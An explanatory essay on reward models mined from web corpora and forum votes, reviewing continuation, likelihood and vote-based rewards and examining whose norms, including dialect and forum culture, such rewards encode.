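# Whose norms get encoded when rewards are mined from web corpora

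## What it means to take a reward from web text

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use this number to choose among a language model's answers, or to train the language model to give answers that score well. The reward is usually based on the choices of annotators, people a company pays to compare two answers to the same question and pick one. Some newer methods instead derive the reward from text already on the web, or from forum users' votes on that text. A reward derived this way is called a mined reward.

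The people who wrote the text or cast the votes did so for other purposes, but their habits and opinions can still affect the score and, through it, what the trained model writes. Whose habits and opinions have this effect depends on choices developers make at several points, from collecting the pages to setting the strength of the training.

### Language models and reward models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the example prompt "The color of the sky", to which the model adds "is" and then, based on the longer text, "blue". The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. If "is" had a probability of 0.6 and "blue" then had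 0.5, the probability of "is blue" would be 0.3.

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. Developers run the model over a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and adjust it to give more probability to the token that really came next. Sun and van der Schaar class this as imitation, and the product is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus. Imitation gives no signal for telling a good answer from a poor one. Conversation has no winner as a game of Go does, so developers have to build the missing reward out of data. Having people write ideal answers is slow and expensive. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier, so the standard raw material is the preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

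A reward model is a converted language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically remove the final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, and replace it with a small one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model starts with its pretrained weights.

To fit the scores to the pairs, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two responses, then

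P(a beats b) = sigmoid(s(a) − s(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that a wins. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response. This loss is 0.20 if the pair marks a as chosen and 1.70 if it marks b, and the gradient on the scores is about four and a half times as large in the second case.

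Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82% probability. For this reason, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that holds scores near zero. A score therefore has no natural unit of quality. It summarises which responses won, and the formula works equally well whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic rule picked the winner.

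### Two uses of a reward

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both use a variant that subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the group's scores, so training favors an answer only if it scores above the group's average.

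*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists degenerate text and mode collapse, in which the model's answers lose their variety, as results of optimizing hard for an imperfect reward. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For one answer, the drift is the logarithm of how many times as probable training has made it. If an answer has a reward of 2.0 and has become 20 times as probable, the logarithm is about 3.0, and a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces the reward to 1.7. The average of that logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the literature refers to the penalty by that name. A heavy penalty also preserves the starting model's way of writing, whether or not it is wanted.

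Best-of-N has no such penalty, and a larger N selects more strongly for high reward. Fan and colleagues tried values of N up to 32 on school mathematics problems. When they trained the reward without the centring term, accuracy peaked at a small N, then fell as N grew, eventually becoming worse than picking an answer at random.

### Paying for judgements and mining them

Mined rewards come in three kinds. A continuation reward comes from training a model to score the real continuation of a web text above continuations taken from other passages, as Fan and colleagues did. A likelihood reward is based on the probability a language model gives to a text, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes such scores as measuring consistency with what the model learned in pretraining. A vote reward comes from training a model to predict which of two forum replies got more votes, as Wang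 and colleagues did with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Developers have sensible reasons for wanting rewards mined from web text. Fan and colleagues begin with cost, but their appendix estimates the cost of having a GPT-4-class model, rather than people, write and judge the answers in ten well-known preference datasets. At the prices they use, about 849,000 pairs would cost some $3,700 to write and $1,980 to judge, or two thirds of a cent per pair. Mining therefore saves little money compared with machine judges. The better argument against machine judges is that they have faults, including verdicts that shift with the order of the two answers. Mining should save much more compared with human annotators, but the appendix does not estimate how much.

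The argument from scale is stronger. Wang and colleagues drew about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, while the three human preference datasets they later used to fine-tune their model held 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. For models that handle images as well as text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites an annotated set of 120,000 human comparisons. But curated datasets can also be large. Fan and colleagues compare their own rewards with models trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI systems had selected together.

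Label quality is another problem, because annotators make mistakes and contradict themselves. They are also often unlike the people who will use the model, and outsiders can rarely find out who they were, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) complain in *Rejected Dialects*. Rewards learned from annotations therefore raise the same concern as mined rewards about whose norms they contain, with less of the evidence open to inspection.

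Some of the apparent noise in ratings is real disagreement. If half of all readers like a blunt answer and half dislike it, an average score describes neither half. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution, which can have several peaks where people disagree. Rewards mined from the web have the same problem, because web writers and voters also disagree and a standard mined reward is still one number. Fan and colleagues suggest that their approach is "potentially less biased" than annotation. This is a conjecture, because their experiments test mathematics, instruction following and safety, and do not compare scores across dialects or social groups.

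### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

A littering experiment helps separate what people do from what they approve of. Psychologists put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When the floor was already covered in litter, 41% threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. Disapproval of littering was presumably just as widespread in both conditions, but the experimenters had changed the visible evidence of what other people do.

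Many people write "thank you!" in forum posts, and in most places it is good manners. On Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, other users may delete it. In the blog post *About Page 2.0 The Quickstartening* (2013), the company defends this practice by saying that removing chit-chat makes answers easier to find, but concedes that newcomers who get no explanation may think it shows a hatred of manners. Not all users accept the rule. *Automatic Prediction of Rejected Edits in Stack Overflow* (2022) reports a manual review of 764 reversed edits and lists adding or removing thanks among the nineteen reasons for reversal.

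Now suppose a developer copies the site. Thanks are rarer in the copy than in what people originally typed, because editors removed some of them to fit their view of a proper post. In a reward built from the text alone, that rarity would count as ordinary usage, and the editors' preference would be mistaken for a fact about how people write.

The three kinds of mined reward relate to this distinction differently. Likelihood and continuation rewards start from what people wrote, after any such editing. Votes are closer to a measure of approval, though only the approval of those who vote. Likelihood can be sensitive to small differences in wording, because two phrases with the same meaning can differ a good deal in how common they are. *RLPR* (2025), a method that rewards a model according to the probability it gives to a reference answer, first multiplied the token probabilities together and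 found that minor changes such as synonyms affected the result too much. Averaging the probabilities worked better.

### Language varieties and beliefs about them

In the evidence on reward models, this matters most for dialect. *DrawL* (2024), a study of image generators, uses "dialect" for any form of a language that belongs to a region or group and has its own rules. It notes that linguists have long agreed that dialects outside the mainstream are fully formed and have their own grammar.

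Researchers in this area have mostly studied two varieties of English. Mire and colleagues define African American Language (AAL) as a variety spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. White Mainstream English (WME) is the variety that US schools and employers tend to treat as standard. To produce matching texts, Mire and colleagues ran WME sentences through a program of grammatical and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. The program turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", dropping the verb and the possessive ending.

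In other papers, AAL appears as African American English (AAE) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and WME as Standard American English (SAE) or Mainstream American English. Mire and colleagues chose "White Mainstream English" partly because "standard" makes white Americans' usage look neutral. They concede that no label is perfect and that white Americans are not a single speech community.

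A language ideology is a shared belief, usually unstated, about whose language is good or correct. The most common is the "myth of the standard language", a term from the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) explains it as the belief that one variety of a language is inherently superior to the rest. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) reject this belief in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, arguing that all varieties are equally capable of expression and that the "standard" is an abstraction no community speaks.

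A reward model could give AAL low scores because AAL is rare in its training text, or because someone judged AAL to be bad writing. Adding more AAL text might help with rarity but do little about a judgement already present in the labels. In practice, judgement can also cause rarity, since people who think a variety is incorrect may remove it from a corpus.

### Where norms can enter

Six steps lie between a person typing on a web page and a model that has trained on the reward.

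1. People write, some of them far more than others. Who takes part is partly a matter of who feels able to: Smith and colleagues note that online harassment, which falls heavily on Black and brown women, can drive people to use online spaces less.

2. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, collects a portion of what they wrote. The mathematical pages that Fan and colleagues used come from Common Crawl, a public archive of this kind.

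3. A quality filter decides which of the pages stay in the corpus. Fan and colleagues took only the higher-rated part of each of their two collections, so a judgement about good pages came before their reward, even though nobody compared responses for them.

4. Developers make preference pairs from what is left. Much depends on the negative sampler, the rule that supplies the rejected responses. If the rejected text is about another subject, the model can win by recognising the subject. If it covered the same subject in another dialect, dialect would be the thing to recognise.

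5. Developers choose a base model to convert, and its earlier training comes along with it. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, gave it a scoring layer and no web training at all, and used it as the reward. A smaller language model trained on that reward went from 27% to 40% on a set of mathematics problems. With the web-trained reward it reached 42%. Most of the gain in that run owed nothing to the mined text.

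6. Developers decide how hard to optimise, through N or through the weight of the drift penalty. Imagine that one answer in ten contains a certain turn of phrase, and that the reward places all such answers above the others, by however small a margin. A single sample has the phrase 10% of the time. The best of 16 has it 81% of the time, and the best of 32 has it 97% of the time.

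## Rewards from how a text continues

A developer can make a preference pair from any web page by cutting it in two, without anyone having to read it. The first part is the prompt, the text that followed is the chosen response, and a passage from elsewhere is the rejected one. Fan and colleagues trained their continuation rewards on such pairs, which likelihood rewards don't require.

### From web page to score

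Fan and colleagues joined mathematical web pages end to end and sliced the resulting stream every 1,536 tokens. In each slice the first 512 tokens are the prefix and the remaining 1,024 are the suffix. Training handles a batch of slices at a time, and the reward model scores every prefix with every suffix in the batch. A batch of three therefore gives nine scores, as in this invented example:

| Prefix | Suffix A | Suffix B | Suffix C |
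|---|---|---|---|
| A: the height of a room | **1.2** | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| B: the path of a light ray | 0.1 | **0.9** | −0.3 |
| C: comparing two fractions | 0.6 | −0.2 | **0.2** |

The bold scores are for the true continuations, and each should be the highest in its row. In row C, the model wrongly gives the text about the room the highest score.

Write s(p_i, r_j) for the score of suffix j after prefix i. For a batch of B slices, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all the comparisons:

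L = (1/B) Σ_i (1/(B−1)) Σ_{j≠i} −log sigmoid(s(p_i, r_i) − s(p_i, r_j))

Rows A, B and C have losses of 0.27, 0.32 and 0.71, so the batch has a loss of 0.43. A model that gave all nine pairs the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

The penalty that keeps scores near zero is calculated from each row by adding the square of the true suffix's score to the average of the rejected suffixes' squared scores. Fan and colleagues average these sums over the rows and multiply by 0.01, which gives 0.009 in the example. Adding 10 to all nine scores would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raise the penalty to 2.17.

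The whole training run used 11 million tokens, or about 7,160 slices. In batches of 32, each slice is the prefix in 31 comparisons, so very little text produces roughly 222,000 comparisons.

The labels are noisy. One of the two corpora, FineMath-4plus, has about 9.6 billion tokens in 6.7 million documents, an average of about 1,430 tokens each. That average is shorter than a slice, so many slices must contain the end of one page and the start of another, and part of the "true" continuation is then about something else. Even a clean slice shows only which text came next, not whether that text was correct, kind or well written. A later section shows that, in the ideal case, the score settles at a ratio of two probabilities.

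### The baseline behind the gains

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models prefer better answers, with parts on mathematics, safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. Fan and colleagues report improvements of up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. They measure these gains against the same language model before any web training, when its new scoring layer still holds random numbers. Five such starting points for Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, averaged about 26%. Most questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

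The table gives the gains, in points, for the main recipe and for versions with one thing changed.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other parts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32, FineMath, cuts anywhere | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| InfiWebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
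| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No penalty on large scores | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

When text is cut only between sentences, the overall gain is smaller than every gain it averages, which is only possible if the numbers come from different points in training. Fan and colleagues call them peak gains. A single saved model may not have gained both 16.1 points on mathematics and 7.7 overall, and choosing the best point by its test score inflates every reported gain.

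The absolute scores are modest. The reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B reached 36.2%, against 74.7% for a Skywork model of the same size trained on curated preference pairs. Fan and colleagues point out that all their models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2, though the 3B Llama model is ninth of twelve and the 1B one is third of four. Their best result, 57.0%, came from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

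The most interesting of these results is the large effect of mid-sentence cuts, which Fan and colleagues attribute to harder negatives. When cuts can fall anywhere, they argue, many slices in a batch come from the same stretch of web text, so the model has to attend to fine details of meaning. Respecting sentence boundaries means discarding many passages, which leaves a batch of unrelated ones. This can be only part of the explanation, because a page of average length does not fill even one slice. Mid-sentence cuts may also teach the model something different, namely which suffix completes a sentence grammatically. The experiment changes both things at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

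### Selecting and training with the reward

A reward that does badly on a benchmark can still be useful for choosing answers. Fan and colleagues tested their reward with best-of-N on two sets of mathematics problems, an instruction-following test and ToxiGen, where the language model answers yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. Their 3B reward gave little or no improvement with the smallest language model. Gains were larger with larger language models, and the 7B reward did better than the 3B one.

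The Skywork models remained stronger in most settings, though the 7B web reward beat at least one of them in several cases, including on ToxiGen. Fan and colleagues summarise each curve by its best accuracy at any N, but a developer without the answers could not tell which N that was. They also ran the 8B Skywork model on some of their web slices, and it too scored true suffixes above false ones. Part of what it learned from curated preferences therefore overlaps with what a model can learn from how text continues.

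Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner comparison, because the untrained scoring layer described earlier serves as a control. These are accuracies in percent for two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, each at its best point in five passes through the training problems:

| Reward used | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
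| Qwen 7B, untrained scoring layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained reward beats at least one Skywork model in three of the four columns, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. It beats its own untrained version every time, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. This consistent gain is some evidence that the reward learned something useful from the web text, but it is weak evidence that web text can replace curated preferences.

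### How "uncurated" the text was

Fan and colleagues describe their approach as learning from "large-scale, uncurated web documents". Although nobody chose the pairs, the pages were curated.

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made FineMath at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They started with pages from FineWeb, an already filtered part of Common Crawl. They prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to rate a sample of these pages on a three-point scale for how useful each would be for studying mathematics up to the early undergraduate level. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to find websites with enough promising pages. After adding sites from two older mathematical corpora, they extracted 7.1 billion pages.

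Hugging Face then repeated the process with a stricter five-point scale, training its *FineMath classifier* on a million of the Llama model's ratings. The classifier and the Llama model agreed on whether a page deserved at least three points for about 88% of test pages. FineMath-4plus contains the pages that scored four or five, minus duplicates and any that a language detector did not recognise as English, which left about one page in a thousand.

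Under the rating prompt, a page can earn its second point "even if it's poorly written", but for the fourth it should resemble a textbook chapter or a tutorial. A page's style, as well as its mathematics, could therefore affect whether it enters the corpus. Hugging Face's *FineMath* documentation lists likely biases towards English, popular ways of teaching and certain kinds of notation, but the list does not include dialect.

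The comparison between corpora does not justify the word "uncurated". InfiWebMath-4plus, the weaker corpus in the table of gains, was filtered by the same classifier with the same cut-off. Fan and colleagues never trained on pages that the classifier had rejected, so their results don't show how well the method works on ordinary web text.

### Whether continuation is less biased

Fan and colleagues did not test their conjecture about bias on different dialects or communities, but we can guess from their account of the negative sampler what such a test would find.

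They expect the suffixes in a batch to share topic, register and vocabulary. If they do, register cannot help the model identify the true suffix, and training does not directly push the score towards one dialect. That would be an advantage over annotators who mark AAL down. But it also means the model never learns from two answers with the same content in different dialects, which is the comparison that matters when the reward is in use. Its scores in that case would depend on the base model's existing preferences, which a later section covers.

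If a batch mixes dialects, the suffix in the same dialect as the prefix should score higher. A reward trained on such batches might favor AAL answers to AAL prompts and WME answers to WME prompts. Users may or may not want this, but it differs from a general preference for WME.

A direct test would take little work because the translation program of Mire and colleagues already produces matching AAL and WME texts. A researcher could put both versions of an answer after the same prompt and compare the scores. Repeating the test with the untrained scoring layer would show how much of any gap came from the web text.

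### The reward already inside a language model

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers do not need to train a reward model, because any model that has learned to predict the next token already contains one.

Li and colleagues' proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues had already connected this approach to language model training in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They treated one such method as ordinary next-token training with an extra term, and used it for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues take the simpler case without the extra term.

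Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a and the text so far, s, a raw number f(s, a), called a logit. The probabilities are

π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(f(s, b)/α),

where α is a constant that controls how strongly the model favors the tokens with high logits. Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from choosing a now and continuing well. The inverse method searches for the Q that makes the observed text most probable when put through the same formula. Next-token training searches for logits that do exactly this. The two problems are identical, so the logits are a valid Q.

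Q covers the whole future, so getting the reward for a single token means subtracting the value of what comes after it. With V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α), and s′ for the text once the token is in place, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Over a whole answer, each V cancels against the next one, except at the start:

R(answer) = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

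The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the reward ranks answers by how probable they are.

Suppose that after "The color of the sky", a model gives "is blue" a probability of 0.30 and "is grey" 0.06. With α = 1, the rewards differ by log 5, or 1.61, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives "is blue" an 83% chance of winning, which is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06). The result is the same whatever the reason "is blue" is five times as probable. Li and colleagues note that responses which occur often in the training data will get higher rewards.

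The algebra is sound, but calling the result a "reward" depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the text comes from experts whose choices are close to the best possible under some true reward. That is a fair idealisation for answers that a company commissioned as good examples, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a similar argument for fine-tuning on demonstrations. For web text, it amounts to assuming that people approve of whatever they commonly write, which treats a descriptive norm as an injunctive one. *LC-ERD* (2026) reuses the proof and describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data, but the derivation does not distinguish logical text from text that is merely common.

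Li and colleagues also prove that the gap between the recovered preferences and the true ones is at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 500-token answer with α = 1 and an ε of only 0.01, the bound is 2.5. The gap cannot exceed 1 by definition, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

A second theorem concerns reinforcement learning on this reward. When a model imitates text token by token, small errors accumulate, and the bound on the resulting loss grows with H². After training on the reward, the bound grows only with H. Repeating the process with a reward extracted from the improved model would change nothing, since the model is already optimal for that reward.

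The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the likelihood reward averaged 70.2% without reward training, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no training. It did very well on chat and safety, but on mathematics it scored 56.7%, below three of the four trained models. The underlying model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose probabilities reflect its instruction tuning as well as its pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about a reward taken from web text alone.

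Li and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the reward for training itself. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

Changing the system prompt changes the reward. With a system prompt for academic work, the reward picked the preferred answer 76.9% of the time on academic questions. With one for entertainment, it did so 30.4% of the time on the same questions. A developer can therefore influence whose preferences the reward reflects, at least between professional fields, and writing no system prompt is also a choice. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or rules.

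### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Another family of methods rewards the model for correctly predicting a piece of existing text from the corpus.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have the model reason in writing before it predicts the next token. For each position it makes eight attempts. If y is the prediction and x is the text that really follows, then

r = 1 if y matches the opening of x byte for byte and ends where a token ends; otherwise r = 0.

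Dong and colleagues present this method as a way to use ordinary web text, but they trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and they skipped tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. On the hardest tokens in their test, the starting model, predicting in the usual way, was 20.4% accurate, and the trained model was 23.8% accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

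They argue that an exact rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward, which is plausible, but it gives no reward for a synonym or a different spelling. Suppose 70% of writers would use one form at some point in a text and 30% another, with no clue about which is coming. A model that always guesses the common form gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that guesses each form as often as writers use it gets 0.58. Ordinary next-token training favors the 70–30 split, whereas this reward favors dropping the minority form. Clues in the earlier text would weaken the effect, since a model that recognized the writer's dialect could predict which form comes next.

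*RLP* (2025) uses a graded reward instead. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next token. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it then gives the true token and the probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. If the probability is 0.2 without the reasoning and 0.4 with it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A common word gets no extra reward for being common, because the copy also gives it a high probability.

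At Tencent, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, moved from tokens to sentences. Their model predicts either the next sentence or a missing one in the middle of a passage, and a second language model judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the real text. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Training maximises

(average reward for next sentences) + λ × (average reward for missing sentences),

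with λ between 0 and 1. The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, online conversations and other web sources, after filtering by rules and by another instruction-tuned model. For mathematics they added selected questions and answers.

After a first round of instruction tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.8% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and 31.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 80.8% and 39.4%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Base, the GPQA-Diamond score rose by 11.6 points and the MMLU score did not change.

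Judging predictions by meaning removes the penalty for synonyms and, in principle, the penalty for writing in another dialect. But the reward then depends on how well the judge understands the dialect. In AAL, "he be working" means that he works regularly. A judge that reads it as a mistake for "he is working" would accept a prediction that he is working now and reject the correct prediction that he works regularly.

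## Rewards from forum votes

To train a vote reward, a developer takes a forum question as the prompt, a reply with more votes as the chosen response and a reply with fewer votes as the rejected one. Both replies answer the same question, which is rarely true of the pairs used to train a continuation reward, and the label depends on how readers reacted. The developer needs a rule for turning vote counts into labels, and the choice of rule can change which reply is labeled as chosen.

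### From vote counts to preference pairs

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used forum votes to get better reward models from a small amount of annotation. They trained the models first on millions of mined pairs, then on a few hundred or a few thousand annotated ones.

On Stack Exchange, the user who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 8 upvotes scores 3. An accepted answer with 6 upvotes scores 4, so it becomes the chosen response. Wang and colleagues later scored answers by upvotes minus downvotes, counting acceptance as one extra upvote. If neither answer has any downvotes, these answers score 8 and 7, and the accepted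 answer becomes the rejected response. The same votes produce opposite labels because the two teams weighted the asker's opinion differently.

Stack Exchange yielded 5.8 million training pairs. Askell and colleagues took another 1.1 million from Reddit, using only about fifty of its forums, called subreddits, that they believed had the best data, such as askscience, personalfinance and malefashionadvice. Wikipedia has no votes, so they made 1.4 million pairs from edits that someone had undone as suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the chosen response. Stack Exchange made up about 70% of the mix because it had the most pairs, not because of a decision about whose preferences should count.

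The mined pairs helped models with more than about a billion parameters, even on tasks that looked nothing like a forum. They helped more when Askell and colleagues replaced the rankings with a cruder label, good or bad. Reward models that started from these labels were more accurate than those that started from rankings, by an average of about 5 points after 500 annotated pairs and about 2 points after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model often has to unlearn a ranking based on votes when the annotators rank things differently.

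Neither scoring rule accounts for how long a reply has had to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 readers see an early reply and 6% upvote it, while 500 readers see a later, better reply and 10% upvote it. The early reply wins by 60 votes to 50. To deal with this, Stanford's Human Preferences dataset, by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, keeps a pair only when the higher-scoring reply was posted later, so it would exclude the pair in this example. The dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits.

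Under this rule, an early reply that deserved to win never counts as beating a later one, and the first reply to a post can never be the chosen response. If long replies take longer to write and so arrive later, the rule will also tend to favor long responses. Stanford also required every reply to have more upvotes than downvotes, so even the rejected replies were liked on balance, and the pairs contain no examples of what voters disliked.

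A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this data picked the preferred reply 72–73% of the time overall, and between 65% and 80% in individual subreddits. Stanford warns that a reward model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when a model trained on cooking questions judges answers about cars. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, covers Reddit and Stack Exchange.

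### Three forums compared

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, first compared sources. They collected 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora (another question-and-answer site), and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, plus one on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests where guessing would score 50.

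| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM (annotated ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Correct over incorrect answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

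Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, with some human checking. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, safety, and reasoning or coding. ArmoRM, a public reward model, is included for comparison.

Stack Exchange scored highest of the three forums on every test, and Wang and colleagues chose it for their main model. Quora scored lowest on RewardBench, but Reddit scored lowest on RMB and on the Chatbot Arena choices, where it was only five points better than guessing.

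Much of Stack Exchange cannot supply pairs, because most posts have a single reply and many replies have no votes. Wang and colleagues still found 15 million pairs, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sorted their tests into three groups.

Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted error or go off topic. Models of every size got steadily better at these tests as the number of pairs grew. Objective tests have checkable answers, such as code or mathematics. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, the 7-billion one improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion one improved on none.

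Subjective tests measure which answer people, or GPT-4, liked better. On these tests, results levelled off early or got worse as the number of votes grew, and the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one.

Wang and colleagues think the cause may be style, especially length. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters had chosen the longer reply, but on only 57% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly while accuracy on the first held steady, so the model was relying less on length. If the people and models that judge answers for a subjective test favor long ones, this improvement would lower the reward model's score on that test.

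A statistical correction for length and formatting supports part of this explanation. With the correction, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training pairs still brought no improvement. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, the test with expert annotators, so length and formatting are unlikely to explain the lack of a trend there. Wang and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the testers' in other ways too.

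The vote reward was more useful as a starting point for training on annotated data. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 annotated pairs, starting from the vote reward raised its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 88.0% to 96.4%. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices rose less, from 63.3% to 64.9%. With 800,000 annotated pairs, the gain on those choices shrank to 0.6 percentage points.

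### Whether it is a world preference

Wang and colleagues say they are modelling "world preference", which they define as "a unified representation of human preferences". The best evidence for this name is that a reward model trained only on votes about mathematics did almost as well on general tests as one trained on the whole site, and slightly better on RM-Bench. Training on Stack Overflow alone, or on the site's many smaller boards, gave similar results. What the model learns from these votes is evidently not tied to one subject.

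But all these boards belong to one network and share a voting system and what Wang and colleagues describe as relatively strict moderation. If Stack Exchange users share a site culture, votes from one board will predict votes from another whether or not people elsewhere agree. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that "users within the same forum community demonstrate consistent preference patterns", which is a much narrower claim than the name suggests.

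Comparing forums is a better test of whether preferences are universal, and results differ between them by up to 17 points. Quora and Reddit votes could be noisier, or their users could like different things. Wang and colleagues removed Quora pairs whose labels conflicted with an existing reward model's predictions, and scores rose on every benchmark. Scores would rise whether the removed labels were mistakes or real preferences that the reward model and the benchmarks do not reflect.

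The choice of site has the same problem. Wang and colleagues picked the forum that scored best on benchmarks made by AI researchers. Many of those benchmarks reward correct, on-topic answers, which clearly favors a site where people vote on technical answers. They then measured the finished model partly on the same benchmarks. Adding millions of votes made no clear difference on the subjective tests, which come closest to measuring what people like. Askell and colleagues' models also had more than a little to unlearn, which suggests that votes don't express one preference common to everybody.

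I therefore think the result is good evidence that a model can learn from Stack Exchange votes to recognise sound answers in many subjects, but weak evidence about what people around the world prefer.

### What a vote records

A reply gets a vote only if moderators leave it up and a reader sees it, has an opinion and bothers to click. Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, according to Stanford.

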